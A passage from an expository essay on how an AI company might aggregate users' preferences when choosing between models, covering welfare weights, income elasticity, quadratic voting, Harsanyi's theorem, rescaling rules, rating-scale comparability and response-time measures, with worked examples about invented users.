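| One transferable good | Money works well | Money may not make up for the loss |
| No wealth effects | Nearly true for each payment | Often false |
| Enough money to pay | Usually true | False for many users |
| Feasible transfers | Often not worth the cost | More worthwhile, but users have more reason to exaggerate |

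For small differences, the largest sum is a reasonable guide to which model could benefit everyone if combined with payments, although arranging the payments may cost more than they are worth. The company still has to choose between adding WTP and adding WTA, which can differ widely even when the amounts are too small for wealth effects to explain the gap. Small payments also leave existing inequality in place. Ana's $26 hardly changes her income, but her income may be why she could offer so much.

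When the stakes are high, there may be no single efficient choice. Suppose Ben faces eviction, and model B is much better than model A at helping him defend his case. He would want $20,000 to give B up, but could raise only $1,000 to get it. Ana would pay $3,000 for A because it saves her time, and would want at least that much to give it up. If the company runs A, Ben can't raise enough to compensate Ana for switching to B, and if it runs B, Ana's $3,000 isn't enough to compensate Ben for losing it. Both outcomes are efficient, so the company chooses between them when it decides who has to pay.

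Lozada (2020), in *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem*, explains that the set of efficient outcomes usually shifts when the distribution of income changes. Glick and Lozada quote an extreme case in which two men are dying in a desert and there is one barrel of water. Whoever owns the barrel at the start will keep it, because no payment is worth dying for. Some medical advice is similar, since a patient may refuse any amount of money to give up a model that would catch a dangerous drug interaction.

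Dollar values are harder to add when people rely on a model for work. If the model determines how much they earn, changing it alters both the value of its output and the amount of money each person has to spend. Users may also value the same small difference in an answer very differently. A clearer explanation of a contract may be worth 20 cents to someone who is curious and thousands of dollars to someone about to sign it, so a company can't tell from the text alone whether it can add the users' dollar values.

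## Correcting for unequal ability to pay

Ana would pay $30 for model A and Ben would pay $8 for model B, but Ana earns eight times as much as Ben. She may be willing to pay more because A matters more to her than B does to him, or because a dollar is worth less to her. To tell these explanations apart, a developer needs an estimate of how the value of money changes with income. The developer can then multiply each user's dollars by a **welfare weight** based on that estimate before adding them up.

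### Deriving the weight

Poorer people usually have more urgent uses for an extra dollar. Economists call the wellbeing a person gets from one more dollar the **marginal utility of money**, and they generally expect it to fall as income rises.

Suppose a user's wellbeing is the value of the model's output plus the value of their money, u(m), where m is income. The most they would pay for a better model, v, is the sum at which the loss of money cancels the gain from the model. If v is small compared with income,

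gain in wellbeing = u(m) − u(m − v) ≈ v · u′(m),

where u′(m) is the marginal utility of money. Multiplying a user's dollar figure by u′(m) therefore converts it into a gain in wellbeing.

The usual assumption is that u′(m) has a constant elasticity, ε. Each 1% rise in income then lowers the marginal utility of money by about ε percent, however rich the person already is. This requires

u′(m) = k · m^(−ε),

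and with k = 1 the utility function is u(m) = m^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or the logarithm of m when ε is 1. If k is the same for everyone, it doesn't affect the ranking of the models, and the weight is simply

wᵢ = mᵢ^(−ε).

An elasticity of 0 gives everyone's dollars the same weight, as under quasi-linear utility. With an elasticity of 1, the weight is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar counts twice as much for someone who earns half as much.

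The developer compares people by assuming that k has the same value for everyone. Nobody can test that assumption by observing people's choices, so Robbins's objection also applies to welfare weights.

### The three users again

With an elasticity of 1 and incomes in thousands of dollars, the weights are 0.005 for Ana, 0.04 for Ben and 0.025 for Caro. The weighted sums are

A: 30 × 0.005 = 0.15

B: 8 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.025 = 0.57

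C: 15 × 0.005 + 6 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.025 = 0.44

The choice changes from A to B. On this measure, Ben alone gains 0.32 from having B instead of A, more than twice what Ana loses.

Since Ana earns eight times as much as Ben and five times as much as Caro, A and B tie when

30 = 8 · 8^ε + 10 · 5^ε,

which gives an elasticity of about 0.28. But C beats both of them at that point. A has the largest sum up to an elasticity of about 0.17, C from there to 0.43, and B above 0.43. The next table converts all the sums into dollars to Ana.

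| Elasticity | A dollar to Ben counts as | A dollar to Caro counts as | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | $1 | $30 | $18 | $26 | A |
| 0.28 | $1.79 | $1.57 | $30 | $30 | $34 | C |
| 1 | $8 | $5 | $30 | $114 | $88 | B |
| 1.3 | $14.93 | $8.10 | $30 | $200 | $145 | B |
| 1.5 | $22.63 | $11.18 | $30 | $293 | $207 | B |

Choosing B over A takes $30 of value from Ana and gives $18 to Ben and Caro, so 40% of the value is lost. The economist Arthur Okun compared such transfers to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the British Treasury, uses this comparison to test how plausible an elasticity is. If one person has twice as much to spend as another, a small transfer from the richer to the poorer still raises total wellbeing with a leak of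 up to 50% at an elasticity of 1, 65% at 1.5 and 75% at 2. Someone who finds a 65% leak unacceptable should use an elasticity below 1.5.

Weights correct the figures less when people can't raise the money. In the earlier eviction example, Ben would want $20,000 to give up model B. With an elasticity of 1, that amount would increase his wellbeing by ln(45/25), or about 0.59. The $1,000 he could raise has a weighted value of 0.04. The weight adjusts for how much a dollar is worth to Ben, but not for the thousands of dollars he would offer if he had them.

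### Evidence on the elasticity

One way to estimate the elasticity is from tax schedules. If a government sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility, then

ε = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

For example, a tax schedule that takes 20% of someone's income and 30% of their last pound implies an elasticity of about 1.6. Other methods estimate the elasticity from how income relates to life satisfaction, how households spread their spending over time and how much insurance they buy. Freeman and Groom review the estimates.

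| Evidence | Elasticity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| UK tax schedules | 1.5 to 1.6 | Taxes also reflect work incentives, avoidance and political bargaining |
| Life satisfaction in a British survey | 1.3 | People may use the answer scale differently |
| UK spending over time | 1.6 | Concerns one person's spending in different years |
| UK demand for insurance | 2.2 | Concerns private attitudes to risk |
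| Foreign aid | Can be below 1 | May reflect how much donors care about foreigners |

The life satisfaction result is consistent across countries. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) used six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and its estimates ranged only from 1.19 to 1.34.

Ben Groom and David Maddison pooled the British estimates and got 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. That interval understates the uncertainty, because the methods measure different things and pooling assumes that one number describes them all. Groom also co-wrote the review that reports this result. He and Freeman do not adopt it, and instead give a plausible range of 1 to 1.5 for Britain. In one survey of economists that they cite, the average recommendation was 1.35 and the median was 1.

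For the invented users, B comes out ahead at every value in this range, so the company wouldn't have to choose one. In closer cases it would have to, because a dollar to Ben is worth as much as $8 to Ana at one end of the range and almost $23 at the other.

### Official weights in Britain and the United States

Governments face a similar problem when a road or a regulation helps some people and harms others. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, allows analysts to weight costs and benefits with the formula

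weight = (national median income / group median income)^1.3.

Analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children. A group with half the national median income then gets a weight of 2.46, and a group with twice the median gets 0.41. Analysts who use the weights must also show the unweighted results, so that ministers can see what difference the weights make. A company could easily adopt the same practice.

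Freeman and Groom recommended in June 2026 that the Treasury lower the exponent from 1.3 to 1.25, mainly for consistency, but their review is not binding. The Treasury also needs an elasticity to compare present and future benefits, because it expects people to be richer in future. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets that elasticity at 1.0. Freeman and Groom accept that inequality between people and inequality between periods are different concepts, but they see no practical gain in using two numbers.

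Calculating a group's weight from its median income can also be inaccurate. Freeman and Groom simulated a British income distribution and found that, if everyone in the poorest fifth receives the same benefit, the average of their individual weights is 4.08. The weight calculated from the group's median income is only 3.44, because it understates how much extra money matters to the very poorest. An AI company that knows only a user's country and subscription plan would have to use much cruder groups. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines another problem, which is that benefits can move between groups after the analyst has counted them. For example, if a better model lets freelancers work faster, competition may lead them to pass some of the gain on to their clients.

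The United States briefly had a similar rule. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing federal regulations, to let agencies weight benefits and costs by income with an elasticity of 1.4. The new version applied from 1 March 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which has no such weights.

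The economist Viscusi thinks the weighting scheme would probably have led any centrist Democratic administration to revoke the circular too. The objections were partly practical, and *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) discusses the modelling and data problems agencies would have faced. But according to a 2025 report from Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, many federal agencies and nonprofit organisations could already calculate the weights.

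### Who makes the value judgement

Part of the dispute is whether weights bring ethics into an otherwise neutral calculation. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, who defends weights, argues that they make a value judgement explicit. An analyst who adds dollars without weights gives everyone a weight of 1, and that choice also needs a defence. The $172 billion estimate of what generative AI is worth to Americans uses this equal weighting.

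*Cost Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, Adler's overview, notes that richer people will pay more for a small reduction in their risk of death. An analyst who gives these amounts equal weights would recommend placing hazardous sites in poor neighbourhoods, even if nobody compensates the residents. Using one average value for everybody avoids this conclusion but has no theoretical basis. If a regulator uses the average to set a product's safety standard, poorer customers may also have to pay for more safety than they want.

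The second problem matters for AI companies that charge for improvements. Suppose a safety check adds $5 a month to the price of a chatbot, and Ben values it at $2 a month. Giving his $2 extra weight can't justify making him buy the check, because the $5 he pays deserves the same extra weight. Weights should therefore apply to costs as well as benefits.

Acland and Greenberg distinguish two kinds of weights. "Utility-weights" adjust for the falling marginal utility of money, which they regard as a correction to the measurement method. "Equity-weights" express additional moral concern for the poor, and they argue that only these require a value judgement. The distinction is useful because a developer could accept utility-weights and reject equity-weights. But utility-weights involve more ethical judgement than the distinction allows. They rely on the assumption that people with the same income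 get the same wellbeing from a dollar. This is reasonable when nothing else is known about those people, and fairness may be a good reason to assume it, but surveys of life satisfaction can't confirm it without assuming that people's answers are comparable.

Income is also an incomplete guide to who gains most. The formula would give a large weight to a student with a small income and wealthy parents, and a small weight to a well-paid user who relies on a chatbot because of a disability. Adler's overview mentions health as another attribute that weights could reflect.

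### Is wealth worth maximising?

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner defended unweighted totals as an ethical standard in *Utilitarianism, Economics, and Legal Theory* (1979). He argued that the law should maximise society's wealth, measured by what people are willing to pay, and that a desire should count only if it is backed by money. He preferred this to maximising happiness because willingness to pay is easier to measure and because people generally become wealthy only by offering something that others want.

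The philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980) with the case of a poor, sick man who owns a book that is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. A rich man would pay $3 for it, though he will probably never read it. If a tyrant takes the book and gives it to the rich man without payment, society's wealth rises by $1. Dworkin denied that this gain makes the outcome better in any respect.

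Posner's supporters can answer that the gain matters as a means, since a wealthier society can do more for everyone. That is a good reason to value total wealth when somebody uses it to help the people who lost, but nobody does so in Dworkin's example.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell offer a stronger defence of unweighted sums in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). They agree that redistribution can be valuable, but argue that governments should redistribute through taxes and keep other rules efficient.

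Suppose the income tax takes 30% of each extra dollar, and a court adopts an inefficient rule that favours the poor and costs people another 1% of what they earn. Together, the tax and the rule discourage work as much as a 31% tax would. If the government instead kept the efficient rule and raised the tax to 31%, it would redistribute as much with the same effect on work, but avoid the waste caused by the inefficient rule. It could share the saving so that everyone was better off. Circular A-4's weights left out the effect on work, though agencies could have estimated it from how taxable income responds to tax rates.

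For the invented users, the argument supports choosing A and taxing Ana to pay for benefits to Ben and Caro. It is most convincing for decisions within one country that repeatedly help the rich, because a legislature can adjust taxes to the overall pattern without following each decision. But the simple version of the argument assumes that people with the same income benefit equally, because an income tax depends on income and not on which model someone prefers. If some high earners prefer B, a higher tax on all high earners makes them pay for a model they didn't want, while low earners who prefer A are compensated for a change they like.

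The tax argument gives a global chatbot company much less reason to ignore differences in income than it gives a national regulator. If Ana lives in the United States and Ben in Brazil, neither government can tax her to compensate him. Foreign aid can move money between countries, but no government sets its aid budget to match the gains and losses from a company's choice of model. Even the Green Book normally counts only effects on people who live in Britain.

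The company could redistribute some of the gains itself by charging less in poorer countries. A price cut can't compensate people who already use the chatbot for free, so the company would have to offer them something else, such as higher usage limits. If it does neither, the case for giving poorer users' preferences more weight becomes stronger.

International weights are also more sensitive to the elasticity. If one country's median income is a tenth of another's, a dollar from the poorer country counts 10 times as much with an elasticity of 1 and 32 times as much with 1.5. The company should adjust incomes for local prices before calculating these weights. It should also account for the chance that its users in a poor country are richer than the median there, in which case the formula would give them too much weight.

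### Equal budgets of credits

A company can avoid asking about incomes by giving every user the same number of credits, which can only be used to influence its decisions. **Quadratic voting** is the best-known way to spend them. One vote costs 1 credit, two votes cost 4, and n votes cost n². In 2019 the Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives ranked spending proposals using a version in which each member had 100 tokens.

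The price rises in this way so that people will buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, who developed the theory, studied a version in which people pay with money. Suppose each vote raises the chance of getting a preferred outcome by p, and that outcome is worth v dollars. A voter who buys n votes expects to gain

p·v·n − n²,

which is highest at n = p·v/2. Someone with twice as much at stake therefore buys twice as many votes. But the stakes here are in dollars, so in a vote between A and B, Ana would buy 30 votes for every 18 that Ben and Caro bought together. The result would be A, as with the unweighted sum.

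Equal credits remove Ana's financial advantage. Suppose a user has c credits and several decisions to influence, with stakes s₁, s₂ and so on. If each vote has the same small effect, the best number of votes on decision j is

nⱼ = √c · sⱼ / √(s₁² + s₂² + …).

With 100 credits and stakes of 3 and 4, the user casts 6 votes on the first decision and 8 on the second. The votes are the same with stakes of 30 and 40, or 0.03 and 0.04. Multiplying all of a user's stakes by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same amount, so the votes depend only on the relative sizes of the stakes. A user who cares little about any of the decisions gains nothing by saving credits, because unspent credits are worthless.

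The invented users can vote for or against each model. The table assumes that each user has 100 credits and that a vote for one model takes support equally from the other two.

| User | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7.1 | −7.1 | 0 |
| Ben | −7.9 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Caro | −7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Total | −7.9 | 5.7 | 2.3 |

B wins, as it does with welfare weights. Ana's and Caro's votes cancel out, even though Ana has $30 at stake and Caro has $10, so Ben decides the result. The ranking is the same as when the developer divides each user's dollar values by their spread, because both methods ignore how much money each user has at stake.

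If Ben and Caro valued every difference between the models at a hundredth of the original amounts, they would cast the same votes and B would still win. Ana would then lose $30, and the other two would gain 18 cents between them. A would win under welfare weights with an elasticity of 1, with a sum of 0.15 against less than 0.01 for B. The weights adjust for how much a dollar is worth to each user and keep the remaining differences in strength, whereas equal credits give everyone the same total influence.

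A company may want users to have equal influence when it sets rules that apply to everybody, for the same reason that elections give each citizen one vote. Credits also improve on ordinary votes when a company has many decisions to make, because users can concentrate their credits on the decisions that matter most to them. But people who depend on the chatbot for many things have to divide their credits among many decisions. A user with a stake of 5 in one decision casts 10 votes on it, while a user with the same stake in each of four decisions casts only 5 votes on each.

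The company could let users spend their credits on something else too, such as extra messages to its best model, so that they would have a reason to save credits when a decision hardly affected them. However, extra messages are worth more to heavy users than to people who rarely reach their limit, so the company would again need to know how much a credit is worth to different people.

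## Putting users on a common scale without money

Giving users equal budgets of credits removes the effect of differences in wealth, but also of differences in how much they have at stake. A better scale would remove only the effect of wealth. The best-known proposal uses gambles, such as the earlier coin toss between models A and B, to measure strength of preference without money.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

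In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that anyone who ranks options for a group must use a weighted sum of the members' utilities if three conditions hold. Each member's preferences follow expected utility theory, so the value of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their chances. The group's ranking follows the same theory. And if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and better for the group if it is also better for someone (a condition called ex-ante Pareto). The group's utility then has the form

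W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b, where every weight aᵢ is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result using the example of dividing fruit between two people. The same steps work for Ana and Ben if the company can give each of them a different model. We give each user's worst model a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. If the users' dollar values also describe their attitudes to gambles, C has a utility of 0.5 for Ana and 0.75 for Ben. On the group's scale, 0 means that both have their worst model and 1 means that both have their best. We want to find x, the group's utility when both have C.

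Consider two ways of tossing a coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Both get C | Both get their worst model |
| Opposite luck | Ana gets C, Ben gets his worst model | Ben gets C, Ana gets her worst model |

In both versions, each user has a 50% chance of C and a 50% chance of their worst model. Neither user minds which version the company uses, so by ex-ante Pareto the two are equally good for the group. Shared luck is worth x/2. Opposite luck is worth half the sum of the value of giving C to Ana alone and the value of giving it to Ben alone, so x equals that sum.

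Now suppose that giving Ana alone her best model is worth a to the group, and giving Ben alone his best is worth b. Ana is indifferent between C and a 50% chance of her best model, and Ben has his worst model in either case, so giving C to Ana alone is worth 0.5a. By the same reasoning, giving C to Ben alone is worth 0.75b. Therefore

x = 0.5a + 0.75b,

which is a weighted sum of the two users' utilities.

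The step with the two coin tosses is the most disputable. With shared luck, the users are always served equally well or equally badly, while with opposite luck one of them always loses out. Someone who cares about equality might prefer shared luck, even though neither user does. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves acknowledges that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject ex-ante Pareto. She also cites the argument that a group should defer to its members' tastes but not to their factual beliefs. For example, two users might both favour a model because each wrongly expects it to take their side in politics, and their agreement would then be a poor reason to choose it.

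The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility theory to the group. Suppose a company has one place in a trial and thinks giving it to Ana would be as good as giving it to Ben. According to the theory, tossing a coin can't be better than giving the place to Ana, but many people would say the coin toss is fairer.

### The Sen-Weymark objection

Even if we accept all three conditions, the theorem doesn't determine which weights a company should use. In the earlier example, reducing the weight of Ana's numbers changed the winner from A to C and then to B, and Harsanyi's conditions allow all three results.

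Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure wellbeing. Ana's 0.5 for C describes how she chooses between gambles. Perhaps C gives her only a quarter of the extra wellbeing that A would, but she dislikes risk so much that she would still accept C instead of a coin toss. In that case, adding her utilities to Ben's would not add up their wellbeing. Weymark argued that even the use of a sum reflects a convenient choice of numbers. Squaring every user's utilities would leave each user's ranking of the models and gambles unchanged, but the group's ranking would no longer follow a weighted sum of the users' numbers.

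Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer this point in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with someone who already has meaningful wellbeing numbers for everybody and ranks outcomes without risk by adding up those numbers. They assume this person can extend the ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, and prove that the wellbeing numbers must then match the gamble numbers, apart from the zero point and unit.

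The intuition is that moving one unit of wellbeing from Ben to Ana leaves total wellbeing the same, so it must also leave the weighted sum of gamble utilities the same. Ana's weighted gain in gamble utility must therefore equal Ben's weighted loss, wherever the two of them start. That is possible only if each extra unit of wellbeing always adds the same amount of gamble utility. In symbols, the equation

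f(z₁ + … + zₙ) = f₁(z₁) + … + fₙ(zₙ)

holds over a wide enough range only if all the functions are straight lines with the same slope.

Given this result, someone who thinks that wellbeing differs from gamble utility, as in the example of Ana's dislike of risk, cannot both add up wellbeing and accept Harsanyi's conditions. But the proof requires people's preferences to vary enough. Fleurbaey and Mongin note that when everyone shares the same goods, it requires that no two people have the same preferences. A company with one model for millions of users will have many users whose preferences match. Fleurbaey and Mongin also give a more general version that relaxes this requirement, but its weights may not be unique or positive. In the main version the weights are unique but may still be unequal.

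Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that words like "wellbeing" probably had no exact numerical meaning before economists had a theory of gambles. She compares this to asking whether a package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" refers to the length of a cube's sides, but not if it refers to the area of its faces or to its volume, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which is meant. On her view, Harsanyi chose one acceptable meaning of an imprecise word, and there is no further answer to whether gamble utility is "really" wellbeing.

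She considers other ways to fix the numbers, such as counting the smallest differences in happiness that a person can notice, or waiting for neuroscience to find a natural measure of happiness in the brain. A company can't use either method now. Her reply is persuasive to the extent that critics can't describe a rival measure, but Ana's case suggests that people have some idea of how much better off they are, separate from their taste for risk. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that two other defenders of Harsanyi had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he did not think it settled the dispute.

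Greaves accepts the objection about weights. A company may therefore be able to use gambles to learn how C compares with A and B for Ana, but it needs something else to decide how Ana's gain compares with Ben's.

### Rescaling each user's numbers

The easiest way to set the weights is to assume that everyone has the same amount at stake. **Equal range** does this by scoring each user's worst option 0 and their best option 1. For the invented users, it produces the following sums.

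| User | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Caro | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |

B wins under this rule, which the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens formally defended under the name **relative utilitarianism**. The rule assumes that the difference between their worst and best options matters equally to all users. That assumption fails for a user who would barely notice which model the company runs, and the scale then stretches that user's slight preference until it counts as much as anyone else's.

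The method keeps some information about strength of preference when there are at least three options. Ben's 0.75 for C, for example, means that he likes it nearly as much as B. With only two options, everyone gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so adding the numbers is the same as counting votes. In the earlier case, where 60% of users mildly preferred response X and 40% strongly preferred Y, X would win by 60 to 40. A company that trains a chatbot on pairs of responses therefore can't recover strength of preference by scaling each pair from 0 to 1.

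Equal ranges also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding an option that nobody wants can change the winner. Suppose the company adds a faulty model D to the list. Ana values it the same as B, but Ben values it at $24 less than A, and Caro at $30 less than A. Ben's and Caro's scales now run from D to B, so the values for A, B and C become 0.75, 1 and 0.94 for Ben and 0.75, 1 and 0.88 for Caro. The sums are 2.5 for A, 2 for B and 2.31 for C, so A wins instead of B. The company could prevent this by fixing the endpoints in advance, for example as having no chatbot and having an ideal one, but it would still have to assume that the distance between them matters equally to everyone.

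**Equal variance** divides each user's numbers by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did with their labellers' prices. One extreme rating distorts the standard deviation less than it distorts the range. The method assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. This assumption fails badly for someone who clicks at random, because rescaling gives random ratings as much weight as considered ones. With two options, equal variance also reduces to a majority vote.

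A third convention gives each user a total of 1 to divide among the options. Kopec and Wang had their students score the snacks this way. If each invented user gives their worst model zero, the sums are 0.67 for A, 1.24 for B and 1.10 for C, so B wins again.

This convention assumes that everyone gets the same total value from the options, which penalises people who like many of them. For example, nine out of ten models might work with a blind user's screen reader. The user values those nine equally and the tenth at zero, so each of the nine gets 1/9. Another user likes only the tenth model, perhaps for its jokes, and gives it the full 1. If the company has to choose between the tenth model and one of the others, the second user's liking for the jokes counts nine times as much as the blind user's need for a model that works with a screen reader.

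All three conventions also assume that users have definite numbers to rescale. Kopec and Wang asked their students whether they already had their snack rankings when they woke up that morning, and whether they had found it hard to put numbers on them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often construct preferences from reasons and values when they need them, and that some of those values may not be comparable on a single scale. A user who can't say how much convenience they would give up for privacy may still enter a number if a form requires one.

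### Whether people use rating scales alike

A company could also ask users to rate outputs on a fixed scale and add up the ratings without rescaling them. This preserves how strongly each user prefers one output to another, because a user who finds two answers almost equally good can give them 70 and 72. But it assumes that a given rating means the same thing to everyone. The assumption fails for a user who never rates anything above 80, because their ratings understate how much they like the best outputs.

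Developers already collect many such ratings. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, list AI training projects that used scales of 3 to 19 points. They also had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on a scale from −5 to +5, and used the answers of about half the group to predict the other people's answers. A method that learned from past answers needed about 54% fewer people than a form of simple averaging to predict equally well. This advantage almost disappeared when the researchers reduced the answers to two categories.

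The finer ratings therefore contained useful information that a yes or no would have lost. Some of the advantage may have come from learning how each person used the scale, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. It also doesn't test whether one person's +3 expresses the same strength of feeling as another's.

Ratings of AI answers across countries raise the same difficulty. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people in 75 countries score answers from 21 language models from 1 to 100. If people in one country gave lower scores on average, they may have liked the answers less or used the scale more strictly. The participants also wrote their own prompts, so they weren't all judging the same text. In the 2026 follow-up, PRISM-X, each person's bids tracked their own ratings, but this doesn't show whether two people's ratings are comparable.

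Survey researchers have tested comparability more directly by asking people to rate the same thing. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, Gary King and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. Respondents in China reported more say than those in Mexico. Both groups then read short descriptions of fictional people and used the same scale to rate how much say those people had. When the researchers used these ratings to correct for differences in how respondents applied the scale, Mexico ranked above China.

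In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave about 3,350 online participants questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. Participants used the scale in substantially different ways, and the differences were related to demographic characteristics. This is a bigger problem for a company than individual habits, which tend to average out in a large group. When ratings are summed, a group that uses only the middle of the scale loses influence, but a uniformly harsh group does not if everyone rates every option, because its harshness lowers every option's total by the same amount.

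Other evidence suggests that ratings are still partly comparable. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, 2022) followed people in three countries over several decades. Those who gave lower ratings to their jobs, homes or relationships were more likely to leave them, and the likelihood rose fairly steadily with each step down the scale. Ratings would not predict actions so regularly if people used the scale arbitrarily. But individuals could still use the scale very differently, even if the pattern is regular across a large population.

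A company could adapt the survey method by having everyone rate two reference answers, one poor and one good. Suppose Ana gives them 20 and 80, and Ben gives them 50 and 60. If Ana rates a new answer 65 and Ben rates it 58, their corrected scores are

Ana: (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75

Ben: (58 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 0.8

Ben's lower rating becomes the higher score. The correction assumes that Ana and Ben see the same difference in quality between the reference answers. That may be plausible if only one answer contains an obvious arithmetic mistake. It is much less plausible if the answers differ in warmth, since Ben may have rated them similarly because he doesn't care about warmth.

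### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Response times can therefore help distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one when choices alone can't.

The **drift-diffusion model**, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions, shows how. A person accumulates noisy evidence for each option and chooses when the balance of evidence reaches a threshold. Let d be the person's utility gap and c their threshold, which represents how cautious they are. With the amount of noise set to 1, the chance of choosing the preferred option and the average time taken are

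P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2cd)) and T = (c/d) · tanh(cd).

Since 2P − 1 also equals tanh(cd), the two formulas combine to give

(2P − 1) / T = d / c.

A few values show what this adds to a record of choices.

| Utility gap d | Caution c | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Average time | Measured strength d/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | Almost 100% | 0.50 | 2 |

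Raising the gap from 2 to 4 hardly changes the choices but roughly halves the response time. But in the last row, a more cautious person with the larger gap gets the same measured strength as the person in the first row. Response times therefore put users on a common scale only if they are equally cautious and equally noisy.

The method would fail for Ben if he read two answers about his eviction slowly because he could lose his home if he made a mistake. His caution would make a strong preference look weak. Reading speed causes a similar problem, because people comparing two long answers spend most of their time reading. A company could measure each person's usual speed on easy comparisons and correct for it, but it would have to assume that people take the same care over important comparisons.

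### Would you rather be Ana or Ben?

The methods so far compare numbers that each user gives about their own situation. A judge can instead rank combinations of person and output. Philosophers call these rankings **extended preferences**, and Kopec and Wang outline a reply to Robbins that uses them.

Different questions produce different comparisons. "Would you rather be Ana with A or Ben with B?" compares their positions, and so provides level comparability. To compare their gains, the company could ask the judge to choose between two coin tosses:

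- an equal chance of being Ana with A or Ben with A
- an equal chance of being Ana with B or Ben with B

A judge who follows expected utility theory and prefers the first toss must think that Ana gains more from A instead of B than Ben loses. Harsanyi used the same idea in his impartial observer theorem, in which someone chooses for a society as if they had an equal chance of being each of its members.

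Unlike rescaling, this method lets a judge give Ben's gain more weight than Ana's because he needs help with an urgent legal problem, while her $30 preference is a matter of taste. But it assumes that the judge understands what each output means to each user. It would probably fail for an isolated person who talks to a chatbot every evening if the judges all have busy social lives and find the attachment strange. Some users who objected to losing GPT-4o might have faced judges like that.

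Judges also have to agree. If Ana would rather be herself with A and Ben would rather be himself with B, the original problem returns when we combine their extended preferences. Kopec and Wang had each group of students try to reach a consensus. In their worked example, the group ranks the vegan with the bar first, followed by the keto dieter with cheese, the instructor with the bar and the fourth member with the Snickers. The students then wrote each person's score for the snack they were paired with below the ranking and checked whether the scores followed the same order.

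A company could use this as an inexpensive check on its other scales. If a diverse panel agrees that Ben loses more than Ana from a change, but giving their scales equal ranges implies the opposite, that is some evidence that equal ranges are wrong for these users.

### A common unit without money

Caradonna and Raines generalise the role that money plays under quasi-linear utility by looking for any change that adds the same amount to everyone's utility. If x is the current situation and φₜ(x) is the situation after t units of the change, the condition is

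uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t, for every user i.

Zero units of the change must leave the situation as it was, and adding two units and then three must have the same effect as adding five. The change doesn't have to involve money. If each person's utility is the logarithm of their consumption, multiplying everyone's consumption by e^t adds t to everyone's utility, so a fixed percentage increase in consumption can serve as the unit.

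The test fails, and the invented users have no common unit, if the company can change only the chances of running A, B or C. On the equal-range scale, Ana's and Caro's numbers add up to 1 for every model, so any change in the chances that helps one of them hurts the other. A common unit has to come from something they both want. For smooth utilities, Caradonna and Raines prove that, under a mild regularity condition, a common unit exists exactly when, in every situation, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate.

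They also prove that once users' utilities share a unit, a planner who can use unit comparisons, treats people equally, and satisfies standard versions of Arrow's conditions must add the utilities up. But the same preferences often permit several units, and these can lead to different choices.

For preferences over gambles, three well-known rules correspond to different choices of unit. Suppose two more outcomes are possible. In N, everyone loses the chatbot, and in P, everyone gets a much better model that the company can't build yet. The invented numbers below represent each user's preferences over gambles, with N set to zero. The differences between A, B and C are the same as before.

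| User | N | A | B | C | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 40 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 18 | 16 | 25 |
| Caro | 0 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 25 |

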